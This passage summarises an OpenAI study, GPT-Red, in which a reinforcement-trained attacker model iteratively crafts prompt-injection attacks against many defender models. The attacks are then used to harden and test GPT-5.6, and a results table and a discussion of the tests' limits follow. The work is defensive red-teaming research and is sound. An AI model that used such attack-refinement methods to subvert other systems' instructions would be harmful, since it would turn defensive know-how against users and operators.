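The largest published experiment comes from OpenAI. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, trained an attacker that specialises mainly in prompt injection. Training it used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning stage of one of OpenAI's recent production models. GPT-Red can try an attack on the defender, study the response and revise the attack before submitting it.

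In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained GPT-Red against many defenders with different weaknesses. This setup resembles the leagues used for games, except that the variety of defenders serves mainly to improve the attacker. The researchers also compared saved copies from a smaller self-play run and found little sign of forgetting, since later attackers were almost always better against both old and new defenders.

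They then used some of GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 and kept others for testing:

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and types of task left out of training | Resisted between just over 50% and 89% |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in scenarios from a public competition | Fewer than 4% succeeded |
| Recorded attacks by people in the same competition | None succeeded, after a correction to one wrongly graded case |

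This is some of the best evidence that protection can extend beyond the attacks used in training. The omitted types of task included all programming with software tools. A smaller experiment also supports using trained attackers, because defenders became more robust against them than against attackers that did not learn.

The tests have limits. OpenAI ran them on its own model, and the human attacks were recordings, so the attackers could not adapt to GPT-5.6. GPT-Red could adjust each new attack, but it had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. A stricter test, like the tests of the repaired KataGo, would freeze GPT-5.6, continue training GPT-Red against it, and also train a new attacker that starts without GPT-Red's learned strategies.
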